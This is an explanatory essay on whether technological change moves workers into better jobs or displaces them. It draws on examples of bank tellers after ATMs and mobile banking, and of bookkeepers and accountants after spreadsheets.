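# Does technology move workers into better jobs or leave them behind? Changes in the job mix and the displacement of individual workers

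## What it means for the job mix to shift and for a worker to be displaced

Technological change shifts the job mix when employers need more people in some occupations and fewer in others. It can also displace individual workers, who lose their jobs, part of their pay, or careers they had trained for. More than 40 per cent of US workers farmed in 1880 and only about 3 per cent did in 1970, according to *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024). These percentages show a large shift in the job mix, but they don't show whether farmers themselves moved into factories and offices or farmed into old age while their children took the factory jobs.

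How the number of jobs in each occupation changes is a separate question from what happens to the workers whose occupations shrink. The first concerns an *occupational mix shift*, which is a change in each occupation's share of total employment. The second concerns *worker displacement*, which is a particular worker's loss of a job, earnings or a career because demand for their kind of work fell.

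### One employment table, three histories

Suppose a small economy has 100 bookkeepers, who record firms' transactions, and 50 accountants, who interpret the records and advise on them. Ten years after accounting software arrives, there are 70 bookkeepers and 80 accountants, and total employment is still 150. These figures are imaginary, but bookkeeping did shrink and accounting did grow in the United States after spreadsheets arrived. The change in this imaginary economy could have happened in at least three ways.

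In the retraining history, 30 bookkeepers study for the accounting exams and take the 30 new posts. In the dismissal history, employers dismiss 30 bookkeepers, who never work again, and hire new graduates as accountants. In the retirement history, 30 bookkeepers retire when they had always planned to, employers don't replace them, and new graduates take the accounting posts. Counting the workers in each occupation at the start and at the end gives the same four numbers in all three histories.

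The histories come apart only when someone counts the people passing in and out. Every change in an occupation's headcount has to come from such movements, which gives an accounting identity:

headcount at the end = headcount at the start + entrants + movers in − movers out − exits

Entrants come from outside employment, typically from school or university. Movers come from another occupation or go to one. Exits lead to retirement or to some other form of non-employment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics relies on the same arithmetic when it projects job openings, adding an occupation's growth to the number of workers who transfer out of it and the number who leave the labour force. For the example, the entries are these:

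| | Retraining | Dismissal | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Movers out | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Exits | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Bookkeepers at the end | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Accountants at the start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Entrants | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| Movers in | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Accountants at the end | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The retraining column differs from the other two because 30 people move from one occupation to the other. The dismissal and retirement columns are identical, since a bookkeeper who cannot find work and a bookkeeper who draws a pension both count as exits. To tell them apart, a researcher needs *linked data*, meaning records that follow the same person over time, and the reason each person left. But the retirement history is harmless only because the 30 would have stopped working at that age anyway. That is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would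 have happened to the same workers without the software, and no record of actual events contains it.

Real occupations also have much more turnover than the example. An occupation's *net change* is the change in its headcount. Its *gross flows* are all the entries, exits and moves that produce that change, and they are usually far larger. *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle* (2023) reports that, among workers who were unemployed between jobs, net flows were an order of magnitude smaller than gross flows in almost every occupation, with managers the main exception. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that in most occupations, departures create many more openings than growth does.

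Turnover on this scale can let an occupation shrink with fewer dismissals. Suppose the number of bookkeepers falls from 100 to 70 over ten years, or by three a year. If seven leave each year for ordinary reasons, employers can hire four replacements and dismiss nobody. But turnover can also hide harm, because an occupation's headcount can stay the same while employers dismiss 50-year-olds and hire graduates in their place.

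Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, worked out a version of the identity for the whole US labour market. They sorted people aged 16 to 75 into ten groups: four kinds of employment, five kinds of unemployment, and one group for everybody outside the labour force. They used household surveys to estimate the proportion of each group that moved into every other group each month. Multiplying those proportions by this month's headcounts gives next month's. Part of their reason was practical, since a decline in one kind of job may well call for a different policy if newcomers are choosing other work than if workers in their prime are dropping out of the labour force. However, the method cannot fully separate the dismissal and retirement histories. The survey lacked usable information on the former occupations of people outside the labour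 force, so the retired and those who had given up looking for work went into the same group.

### Measuring the shift with a single number

To reduce a whole table of occupations to one figure, researchers often use the *dissimilarity index*. For each occupation they take the change in its share of total employment, ignore the sign, add up the changes and halve the sum:

D = ½ × Σ |share at the end − share at the start|

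In the example, bookkeepers fall from 66.7 to 46.7 per cent of employment and accountants rise from 33.3 to 53.3 per cent. Each share changes by 20 points, so the changes sum to 40 points. The index is half that sum, 20 points, because the sum counts each shift twice, once as a loss for one occupation and once as a gain for another.

The index comes from research on residential segregation. According to the Census Bureau, a 1955 article by Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Duncan made it the standard measure in that field for some twenty years. There it is interpreted as the proportion of a group that would need to move for the two distributions to match, as TU Delft's *Measuring segregation with the Dissimilarity index* explains. Applied to employment, this gives 20 per cent of 150, or 30 jobs. That figure need not equal the number of people who changed occupation, which was 30 in the retraining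 history but zero in the dismissal and retirement histories.

Deming and colleagues use the same sum without halving it and call the result "churn", so the example would score 40 points on their scale. They illustrate it with an economy of a hundred occupations, half of which hold 0.5 per cent of employment each and half 1.5 per cent. If the two halves swap shares, churn is 1, or 100 points, while the dissimilarity index is 0.5. Comparing 20 broad occupational groups decade by decade since 1880, they found that the years from 1940 to 1970 were the most turbulent and that the 1990s and 2010s were among the calmest. They acknowledge that their measure does not capture the move from the countryside to a town that generally came with leaving agriculture.

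The index is also unaffected by the total number of jobs, because it is calculated from shares. If employers dismissed half the bookkeepers and half the accountants, 75 people would be out of work and the index would be zero. If 30 bookkeepers lost their jobs and no firm hired any accountants, the index would be about 8 points, less than half its value in the retraining history, where nobody lost anything. The width of the categories matters too. If a statistician filed both occupations under "financial staff", the index would be zero in all three histories. The index is a serviceable measure of how much the job mix has changed, but it is a poor guide to how many people have suffered from the change, and a high value is not evidence that anyone has.

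### Displaced tasks and displaced workers

The word "displacement" adds a difficulty of its own, because writers on technology use it for different things.

In economic theory, displacement usually refers to tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. The *displacement effect* is the loss of demand for labour when automation moves tasks from people to machines. Two other effects work against it. The *productivity effect* arises because automation makes production cheaper, so firms sell more and need more labour for the tasks that people still do. The *reinstatement effect* arises when firms create new tasks at which people have the advantage over machines.

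Automation can reduce labour's share, the part of an industry's value added that is paid in wages, and still raise total wages if value added grows enough. Suppose an industry adds value of 100 and pays 60 of it in wages, and automation then lowers labour's share from 60 to 50 per cent. Total wages fall to 55 if value added grows to 110, stay at 60 if it grows to 120, and rise to 65 if it grows to 130. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, automation always reduces labour's share, but it may raise or lower the demand for labour, depending on how much productivity grows. New tasks always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour. The worst case for workers, according to the argument Deming and colleagues report, is a "so-so" technology such as the automated supermarket checkout, which takes over people's work without making production much cheaper.

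The productivity effect can be very large. James Bessen of Boston University reports in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016) that nineteenth-century machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs grew. Cloth became cheap, and buyers wanted far more of it. The growth in jobs depended on the two per cent of the labour that remained, because with complete automation, making more cloth would not have required more weavers. Complete automation has been rare. Many of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census had vanished by 2010, often because customers no longer wanted the service, but Bessen could attribute only the disappearance of elevator operators largely to automation.

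All of this concerns tasks and the total demand for labour, not individual workers. In the bookkeeping example, the software could take over the same ledger work whether the 30 bookkeepers retrained, were dismissed or retired, and the task displacement would be the same in each case. Likewise, reinstatement does not mean that displaced workers find new work, because a new task may well go to a new graduate.

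Labour statisticians, by contrast, use "displaced" to describe people. In *Worker Displacement* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics applies the term to employees aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 7.4 million Americans were displaced, including 3.3 million who had been with their employer for at least three years. Of this long-serving group, which the bureau follows most closely, 66 per cent had work again by January 2026. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another and reported their pay, only about half earned as much as before.

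These figures count real losses and are the closest official American statistics come to the dismissal history, but they don't show how many people technology displaced. The list of reasons doesn't include technology, so a post abolished after the employer bought software is recorded the same way as one abolished to save money in a slump. The figures exclude the self-employed, so they miss a freelance bookkeeper whose clients have all bought the software. They also count displaced workers regardless of what happens to them next, including a bookkeeper who lost a post and is now a well-paid accountant.

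Bessen uses "displace" in nearly the opposite sense from the statisticians. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) distinguished between machines that "replace" workers overall and machines that "displace" them to different jobs requiring new skills, and argued that information technology had mostly done the latter. A displaced worker in this sense has found other work. The retraining history would be a pure case of displacement for Bessen, but the statisticians might count no displaced workers in it, provided that the bookkeepers left before anyone abolished their posts.

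Bessen's evidence consists of headcounts. He compared the growth of five broad occupational groups over three decades and found that jobs in the three groups that used computers most had grown faster than the labour force. Only manufacturing had shrunk, by 5 million jobs, and growth elsewhere had made up the loss. This is good evidence on his main question, whether computers were causing mass unemployment. But the dismissal history would produce similar headcounts, since employment there stays at 150 and accounting, an occupation that uses computers, expands. Headcounts therefore cannot support the claim that workers were displaced *to new jobs*, if that means the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

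It is safest to use "task displacement" when a machine takes over a task people used to do, whether or not anyone is worse off, and "worker displacement" only when a worker is worse off as a result.

### Why more skilled jobs need not mean that anyone moved up

A growing share of skilled jobs can raise average pay whether or not existing workers earn more. Suppose that bookkeepers in the example earn $40,000 and accountants $70,000. Average pay among the 150 people at work then rises from $50,000 to $56,000 in both histories. In the retraining history, it rises because 30 people each earn $30,000 more. In the dismissal history, nobody who was working at the start earns more at the end. Thirty bookkeepers go from earning $40,000 to earning nothing and drop out of the average, and 30 graduates enter it at $70,000.

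Deming and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2022, high-paying occupations gained slightly more than 4 percentage points of US employment, while low-paying and middle-paying occupations lost about 2 points each. They call this "skill upgrading", which fairly describes the jobs. But their figures come from repeated surveys of different people, so we can't tell from them how many people with low- or middle-paid jobs in 2016 had better ones by 2022.

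Work can move from one occupation to another without the workers moving with it. Before the 1980s, a graphic designer would draw a page and send it to typesetters, who set the type and pasted up the page. The designer then marked corrections and sent it back for them to redo. Desktop publishing software let designers make the corrections on screen, and it soon made sense for them to compose the whole page themselves. Employment in typesetting fell and employment in design rose. As Bessen puts it, designers with computers substituted for typesetters. These employment changes don't show how many typesetters became designers.

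Some evidence also suggests that people leave shrinking jobs for worse ones. *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, by Cortes, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, examines the demographic groups behind the decline in *routine* jobs, which are made up of tasks that follow explicit rules. The same groups account for a substantial part of the growth in non-employment and in low-wage manual work. Because the findings describe groups and don't follow individuals over time, they only suggest what happened to particular people. In the paper's model, advances in automation alone explain a relatively small part of these changes.

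### Losing without being dismissed

Workers can lose out without being dismissed. The 70 bookkeepers who keep their jobs may be paid less because software has made part of their skill common. If their pay falls by a tenth, they lose a total of $280,000 a year, as much as if employers had dismissed seven of them. Displacement statistics would miss this loss because all 70 would still have their jobs.

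Graphic designers, who had gained work at the typesetters' expense, later diverged in pay as demand moved from print to websites and then to mobile phones. The most capable designers taught themselves the new tools, and Bessen reported that by 2015 the top tenth earned six-figure salaries. The median designer still worked mainly in print and had seen no real growth in pay for 30 years. Bessen argues that new skills are hard to acquire because schools lag behind the technology and employers hesitate to train people who may leave, so only some workers benefit from learning them. The pattern appears to extend well beyond design. In Bessen's 2016 estimates, computer use is associated with wider pay gaps within occupations, enough to account for 45 per cent of the growth since 1990 in the gap between the 90th percentile of American wages and the median. These estimates are correlations across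 occupations, and they do not establish whether the median designer lost anything, which depends on whether that designer's pay would have risen without the technology.

Early retirement makes this problem worse. Suppose the 30 bookkeepers in the retirement history had meant to work until 65 but left at 60 because the software had made their work scarce and unpleasant. Each would lose five years' pay, or $200,000, not counting any pension, yet the records would still show 30 ordinary retirements. Displacement is also hard to distinguish from retirement in the official figures. Among the long-serving workers whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as displaced between 2023 and 2025, 9 per cent of those aged 25 to 54 were outside the labour force in January 2026, compared with 21 per cent of those aged 55 to 64 and 49 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Some of these older people would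 have stopped work by then anyway, but the published tables don't separate them from those who would have carried on.

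## Cash machines, mobile banking and bank tellers

Bank tellers serve customers at a branch counter, where they take deposits, cash cheques and pay out money. Politicians have cited them on both sides of the debate over whether machines destroy jobs. In 2011 President Obama used the automatic teller machine (ATM), or cash machine, as an example of how businesses manage with fewer workers, according to the Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). Vice President J. D. Vance has since claimed that the United States has more tellers now than when the ATM was created. Oks (2026) quotes and disputes this claim in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. The debate is about the number of tellers, which doesn't show what happened to the people who were working at the counter when the machines arrived.

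The first American ATM opened at a branch of Chemical Bank on Long Island in 1969. The United States had about 100,000 ATMs by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015. By Oks's figures, a transaction cost banks 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter. Yet the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

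### Fewer tellers in more branches

Bessen's explanation is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks competing for market share opened more of them. Because the machines handled withdrawals and simple deposits, a branch in the average urban market needed only 13 tellers in 2004, compared with 20 in 1988, but the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, and selling them the bank's more profitable services.

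Together, however, these figures imply a small fall in the number of urban tellers. A thousand urban branches in 1988 would have had 20,000 tellers. By 2004 there would have been 1,430 branches with 13 tellers each, or 18,590 tellers, which is 7 per cent fewer. Banks would have needed 54 per cent more branches to keep the total at 20,000. Rounding can't explain the fall, because even if the true averages were 19.5 and 13.5, the total would still have fallen by about 1 per cent.

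So something else must have held up the national count. Bessen's figures leave out small towns and the countryside. They also describe the average urban market, so growth in cities with unusually large branches could have raised the total while the average fell. The US population grew by about a fifth over the same 16 years, and more people would have needed more branches with or without cash machines. Deregulation also helped by removing limits on opening branches and on banking across state lines. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) describes deregulation as the main force reshaping the industry in that period.

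If banks would have opened some of the new branches anyway, the number of tellers in 2004 should be compared with the number who would have worked that year without the machines, which is larger than the 20,000 of 1988. The table shows this comparison for the thousand branches above, assuming that without machines every branch would still have needed 20 tellers.

| How many of the 430 new branches opened because of ATMs | Tellers in 2004 without ATMs | Tellers in 2004 with ATMs | Difference |
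|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 18,590 | −7% |
| Half | 24,300 | 18,590 | −23% |
| None | 28,600 | 18,590 | −35% |

On Bessen's urban figures, then, the machines left between 7 and 35 per cent fewer teller jobs than there would otherwise have been. This range assumes that the machines caused the whole fall in tellers per branch, which is doubtful. *Potential employment effects of the restructuring of retail banking* (1997), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warned that banks were replacing traditional offices with supermarket branches and expanding their telephone centres, and that both changes could eliminate jobs. If the 430 new branches were small, with five tellers each, the thousand older branches would still have had about 16 tellers each in 2004, and there would be a smaller fall to attribute to the machines.

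The timing doesn't fit neatly either. Bessen notes that total bank employment surged from the 1970s to the early 1980s, partly because of deregulation. Banks installed most of their cash machines after that surge. Employment then fell through the 1990s, which Bessen associates with the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among American savings institutions. The number of machines roughly tripled in that decade, reaching about 320,000 in 2000, based on Oks's figure of 1,135 ATMs per million Americans. After 2000 teller employment did grow, by 2.0 per cent a year on Bessen's measure, which converts all hours worked into full-time jobs. The savings failures are a plausible reason for the slump, and the timing doesn't prove that the machines caused it, but it makes the national count weak evidence that cash machines created teller jobs.

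### When automation adds jobs to an occupation

The principle behind Bessen's account is sound, and the condition under which it works is easy to derive. Suppose that making one unit of a product takes an amount of labour *a*, and that buyers take a quantity *Q*. Employment is then *a* × *Q*. Suppose also that labour is the only cost and that competition forces firms to pass all their savings on to buyers, so that the price falls in proportion to *a*. How much more people buy depends on the *demand elasticity*, ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If ε is constant, *Q* is proportional to *a* raised to the power −ε, and therefore:

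employment is proportional to a × a^(−ε) = a^(1 − ε)

When automation reduces *a*, employment rises if ε is above one and falls if ε is below one. If a machine halves the labour needed for each unit and ε is 2, customers buy four times as much and employment doubles. If ε is 0.5, they buy only about 1.4 times as much and employment falls by roughly 30 per cent.

Bessen's other main example is the nineteenth-century weavers. Power looms did 98 per cent of the work on each yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose, which required output to grow more than fiftyfold. Weavers' pay also rose sharply compared with other workers' late in the century, because their remaining skills, such as minding several looms at once, had become more valuable. But Bessen adds that factory wages first stagnated for decades, until employers standardised the skills needed to use the technology and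 the training for them. A weaver who started work early in that period might have seen little of the gain. The growth in factory jobs also doesn't show whether hand weavers ever got one.

Banks meet the condition less easily than textile mills, because tellers' pay is only part of the cost of a branch. If labour makes up a share *s* of the cost, a one per cent saving in labour lowers the price by only *s* per cent, and for small changes ε has to exceed 1/*s*. Suppose, only for illustration, that tellers accounted for half of a branch's costs. Cutting their number by 35 per cent would then make the branch 17.5 per cent cheaper to run, before paying for the machines. Even if this saving explained all of a 43 per cent increase in branches, the elasticity would be about 1.9. Bessen would be right to call this demand elastic, but the number of tellers would still fall, as it did in the calculation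 for urban branches. The required elasticity is higher still if banks keep part of the saving as profit, although higher profits per branch also give them a reason to open more.

### What the machines did inside particular banks

Banker and Kauffman (1989), in *Quantifying the Business Value of Information Technology*, studied 87 branches and 78 ATMs of a large commercial bank in south-eastern Pennsylvania over three months of 1986, when ATMs were still spreading. They calculated how many teller hours each branch used per transaction and estimated how this depended on the mix of deposits and other business, separately for branches with and without an ATM.

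Tellers at branches with an ATM took about 40 per cent longer to process a deposit than those at branches without one. The researchers thought this was probably because customers used the machine for simple deposits and took complicated ones to the counter. This fits Bessen's idea that partial automation changes the remaining work, but the result was statistically significant only at about the 10 per cent level, and other kinds of transaction showed no clear difference.

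Banker and Kauffman also estimated how much work a machine took away from tellers. After allowing for local income, passing traffic and similar influences, they found that machines at branches handled more transactions than machines elsewhere, and they treated the extra transactions as work that tellers would otherwise have done. One suburban ATM processed 18,507 transactions in the three months. They estimated that about a quarter of these replaced transactions at the counter, which at 90 cents each saved $4,218 of teller labour, or roughly $17,000 a year. Divided among the seven tellers that Bessen's average branch later lost, this comes to about $2,400 each. Customers may well have used the machines far more by 2004, but in 1986 a single ATM replaced far less than the work of seven tellers.

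These estimates compare different branches at a single point in time, so they can't show how any branch changed after it got an ATM. Banker and Kauffman wanted before-and-after data, but the bank had recently reorganised and they could not get any. The bank also seemed to favour its busiest branches when placing ATMs, which makes it harder to separate the effect of an ATM from the reasons for installing it.

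Managers also had to decide what to do with the tellers' freed time. In *It's Not Just the ATMs*, Hunter and colleagues examined job content and earnings at two American banks that were introducing new technology and restructuring. College-educated workers earned more as a result. The banks followed different strategies for lower-skilled jobs, with different effects on tellers in particular. Hunter and colleagues concluded that technology makes it possible to reform a workplace but does not determine how the reform affects jobs and pay. Although two banks are a small sample, the findings cast doubt on the idea that cash machines automatically turned tellers into better-paid salespeople, as summaries of Bessen's account can suggest.

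### The fall since 2010

The growth in teller jobs has ended. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* put the number of tellers at 544,150. By May 2023 the bureau's count had fallen 37 per cent to 340,820. Its latest figure, in *Tellers*, is 339,200 jobs in 2025, and the bureau projects a further 13 per cent decline to 294,500 by 2035.

Oks gives a steeper decline, from 332,000 tellers in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, because those figures include only people working full-time. The choice of count also affects whether Vance's claim is true. Oks calls it wrong, but the 2025 figure is still above the Ford School's figure for 1970, if the two counts are comparable. Even if the claim is true, it is weak support for the optimistic story, because the workforce is much larger than it was in 1970. As Oks points out, tellers' share of employment was falling even while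 their number rose, so the job mix was moving away from them throughout.

Oks attributes the fall in teller numbers to the smartphone. Cash machines took over some of the tellers' tasks, but customers still came to branches, so banks had a use for staff who could answer questions and sell products. Banking apps let customers check balances, make payments and deposit cheques from anywhere, so they have much less reason to visit a branch, and a branch without visitors has little use for tellers, however good they are at selling. In terms of the elasticity condition, cash machines made branches cheaper while customers still wanted them, whereas apps reduced the number of branches that customers wanted at any given cost. Oks concludes more generally that reorganising an activity displaces workers more than automating individual tasks within the existing system does.

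It is a good explanation of why a technology with no obvious connection to tellers could harm them more than the automated teller machine did. But branch closures can account for only part of the fall in teller employment. Oks reports that commercial bank branches per person have fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2009. The population has grown by about 11 per cent since then, so the number of branches has fallen by roughly 22 per cent. Teller employment fell by 38 per cent between 2011 and 2025. The dates and institutions don't match exactly, but on these figures the average surviving branch must have lost about a fifth of its tellers. Fewer visitors could explain that loss, but so could further automation of tellers' tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects branches to need fewer tellers partly because of improved ATMs that can issue debit cards, and video kiosks through which one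 teller can serve customers at several branches.

The financial crisis of 2008 is another possible cause, since branch numbers peaked just after it. Oks replies that banks employed about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007, and that the decline continued after the banks had recovered. Keil and Ongena (2024), in *The demise of branch banking*, tested the crisis explanation alongside technology and mergers, using 26 years of data on branches in 3,143 US counties. They measured technology by counting references to it in banks' annual filings. Banks at the 90th percentile for such references were 29 per cent more likely to close a given branch than banks at the 10th. For the proportion of bad loans, their measure of a bank's fragility, the same comparison gave a figure of 30 per cent. Fragility helped explain when individual banks closed branches, but it could not explain a decline lasting more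 than a decade, because banks had not become steadily weaker over the long run.

Mergers had a stronger association with closures. A recently merged bank was 21 per cent more likely to close a branch than a bank that had not merged, and 215 per cent more likely where the merging banks' networks overlapped, since a merged bank doesn't need two branches on the same street. However, American banks had been merging for decades before branch numbers began to fall. Narayanan and colleagues show that the earlier mergers sharply reduced the number of banks but not the number of branches, while both have declined since 2010. Mergers may well determine which branches close, but something else must have changed to make banks want fewer of them.

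Keil and Ongena also report a result that fits poorly with Oks's argument. Branch closures were more closely linked to technology banks use internally, to collect and process information, than to technology for customers, such as online banking. Banks whose filings referred more to customer technology were more likely to open branches. A bank may need fewer branches if software lets its head office assess borrowers remotely, even if its customers never use an app. Keil and Ongena stress that their results are correlations and may reflect reverse causation, because a bank that has closed branches has good reason to promote online banking.

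Studies of bank customers give Oks more support. Narayanan and colleagues compared branches of the same bank in the same year, which removes differences in the technology that banks offer. Banks were more likely to close branches in areas with well-educated residents who owned shares, the people most inclined to bank online. Mobile phone location data showed that residents of these areas visited branches less often. They were also quicker to move their savings for better interest rates, so banks made less money from their deposits. The effect grew sharply after the pandemic, when many people had learned to do without a branch. Jiang, Yu and Zhang used the fact that 3G mobile networks reached different places at different times, and found that the arrival of 3G led banks to shrink their branch networks. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation with company filings, which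 record what a bank chose to write about rather than what its customers used.

These studies suggest that mobile and online banking is the most likely single reason for the decline in branches. They also suggest that mergers and internal software contributed substantially, and that the crisis triggered closures at some banks. Oks's emphasis on the iPhone is too narrow, since customers could bank on their home computers from the 1990s. It is reasonable to infer that branch closures led to lost teller jobs, but all three studies measure branches and none tracks what happened to the tellers.

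### The people behind the counter

The standard account of the ATM does not show what happened to individual tellers. Bessen reports that the number of tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13, which could have happened through retraining, dismissal or retirement, as in the bookkeeping example. The tellers whom banks valued for their selling skills in 2004 might have been the same people who handled cash in 1988, or new recruits who had replaced them.

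Turnover among tellers is high enough that banks could have shrunk the occupation with few dismissals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 26,800 openings for tellers a year until 2035, while the number of jobs falls by about 4,500 a year. This implies that around 31,000 tellers, or one in ten, will move to another occupation or leave the labour force each year. Between 2011 and 2023 the number of tellers fell by just under 4 per cent a year. If tellers were leaving at a similar rate then, banks could have made the whole reduction by not replacing them. They may not have done so, because when a branch closes, all its tellers lose their posts at once, and the nearest vacancy may be in another town.

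Kiernan's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* gives a partial picture of where departing tellers went, using career histories compiled by the Burning Glass Institute, an American research organisation. Within three years, 64 per cent of tellers won a promotion, but many of these promotions were only from teller to senior teller. Most added about $6,750 a year. Only 4 per cent of tellers moved into higher-paid roles such as loan officer, for which employers usually want a degree, and 83 per cent of tellers have no bachelor's degree. There is no matching figure for tellers before the machines or the apps arrived, so the data don't show whether technology made such moves less common.

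Part of the decline may also reflect changes in job titles. Kiernan writes that banks have introduced "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers", who do some of the teller's old work but also sell products and know more about lending. A teller whose employer renames the job could drop out of the count while still working at the same bank. These newer jobs pay more than a teller's, but their pay has fallen from nearly $70,000 a year when they first appeared in the early 2010s to a median of about $52,000 now.

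Tellers' median pay rose by 75 per cent, well ahead of inflation, from $24,590 in May 2011 to $43,030 in May 2025. Some of that may be a real gain for people who stayed, but the median would also have risen if banks cut their lowest-paid posts first. The loss is clearer for young people looking for a first job, since advertised vacancies for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010, by Kiernan's count. Those who miss out will not appear in any record of displaced workers, because they never held the job.

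*Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm* (Sadun, 2026) presents research that tracked the tasks of individual employees at a large Latin American bank over time. The bank introduced a mobile app that automated routine transactions, and because it did this in stages, the researchers can compare workers affected early with those affected later. The bank then redefined employees' roles and performance criteria to prioritise complex work, such as lending to small and medium-sized businesses. Neither change displaced any workers. Because the changes came one after the other, the researchers can examine the effect of the software separately from that of the reorganisation, a distinction Hunter and colleagues had insisted on. The research covers the bank's existing workforce, which may include more than its tellers. It concerns how people adapt when their employer keeps them on, an assurance that American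 tellers whose branches closed did not have.

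## Spreadsheets, bookkeepers and accountants

Writers on automation often cite accounting software because it seems to have shrunk one occupation and expanded a neighbouring one. The United States has fewer bookkeepers and accounting clerks than in 1980 but more accountants, and popular accounts attribute both changes to the electronic spreadsheet.

### What VisiCalc automated

Before the late 1970s, a spreadsheet was a sheet of ledger paper with rows and columns. Many of its figures were calculated from others, so anyone who changed one had to erase and recalculate every figure that depended on it. Suppose a shop's yearly plan has a column for each month and rows for sales, costs, profit and cash in the bank. To show the owner the effect of a higher price, an accountant would have to calculate 12 new figures for sales, 12 for profit and 12 for cash, and redo the annual totals. In Goldstein's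 *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, a 2015 radio report, the Boston accountant Allen Sneider recalls that a single change could take a day.

Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, watched a lecturer do this on a blackboard in 1978 and thought a computer could do it. Bricklin and a friend, Bob Frankston, wrote VisiCalc for the Apple II computer, and it went on sale in October 1979. When the user changed a number, the program recalculated everything that depended on it within seconds. Sneider became its first registered owner. Clients then began asking what would happen if they hired more people, charged a little less or borrowed more money, because the answers now took so little work.

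An imaginary example shows how this could hurt clerks and help accountants. Suppose each such analysis takes eight hours of a clerk's arithmetic at $10 an hour and one hour of an accountant's judgement at $20, for a total of $100. The spreadsheet eliminates nearly all the arithmetic, and the cost falls to about $20. If the client now orders three analyses instead of one, the accountant works three hours instead of one. Any increase in orders gives the accountant more work because each analysis still takes an hour of judgement, but it restores few of the clerk's hours. Total hours fall from nine to about three, so the example gives no reason to expect as many new accounting jobs as lost clerical ones.

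### Checking the popular figures

The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* reports that the United States had about 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and about 600,000 more accountants by the mid-2010s than in 1980. These are the usually cited figures, and they come from Planet Money, an American radio programme and podcast about economics.

Census data support the figure for clerks. *Expertise*, by the MIT economists Autor and Thompson (2025), estimates that the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, a loss of about 510,000. If anything, the popular figure understates the shift, because total US employment grew by more than half over those years. If clerks had kept their share of employment, there would have been about 2.5 million of them in 2018, more than twice the actual number.

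The 600,000 accounting jobs added between 1980 and 2015 are less impressive when compared with growth in the whole workforce. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology’s Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites an analysis of official data that found 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier, which implies a little over 1.9 million at the end of the 2010s. If there were between 1.7 and 1.9 million in 2015, there were between 1.1 and 1.3 million in 1980, and the occupation grew by between 46 and 55 per cent. Total employment grew by about 50 per cent over the same period. This comparison is rough because it combines figures from different sources, but it suggests that accountants did little more than keep pace with the workforce. Spreadsheets may still have raised demand for accountants while something else held it down, but the 600,000 extra jobs are not evidence of that,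 because an occupation unaffected by spreadsheets could have grown as much.

The Census Bureau also revises its list of occupations from time to time, so some apparent changes in employment between 1980 and 2015 may only reflect new definitions. Autor and Thompson reduce this problem by using 303 occupations defined consistently in both years. They cannot correct for employers who rename jobs, as banks may have done with some tellers. A bookkeeper retitled "staff accountant" could be counted in the growing occupation instead of the shrinking one.

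The spreadsheet was also probably not the main cause of these changes. A bookkeeper's main work is to record transactions and reconcile them with bank statements, and VisiCalc did neither. Programs designed for bookkeeping came closer to replacing that work. According to Kim, Sutherland and Vetter (2025), in *Business Software Adoption Through the Lens of Directed Technological Change*, Intuit launched QuickBooks in 1992 for small business owners who knew little about accounting. By 2005 it had about three million customers and an estimated 74 per cent of its market. Yet in the early 2000s, more than 20 years after VisiCalc, many private firms still had employees prepare their accounts on spreadsheets or on paper, so a firm could evidently use spreadsheets for years and still need a bookkeeper. The fall in clerical jobs is therefore better evidence of the effects of several generations of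 office software than of the effects of VisiCalc.

### Did the clerks become accountants?

Bookkeeping clerks and accountants deal with the same records, but the jobs have different entry requirements. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, some employers hire bookkeeping and accounting clerks with only a high school diploma, while others want some college courses or a degree. Accountants typically need a bachelor's degree in accounting or a related field. Fortune (2024) reports that candidates essentially need five years of college to become certified public accountants, a licence that many of the better jobs require. In May 2024 the median clerk earned $49,210 a year and the median accountant $81,680. The gap of more than $32,000 gave clerks a good reason to move up, but those without a degree would first have had to pay for several years of study.

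Some clerks did have degrees, and others may have studied in the evenings. Neither Planet Money's figures nor Autor and Thompson's track individual clerks between jobs, so they can't show how many made the move. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay based on their research, Autor and Thompson judge that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose expertise has become obsolete, and observe that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers. The entry requirements make a similar outcome plausible for clerks, although this is an inference.

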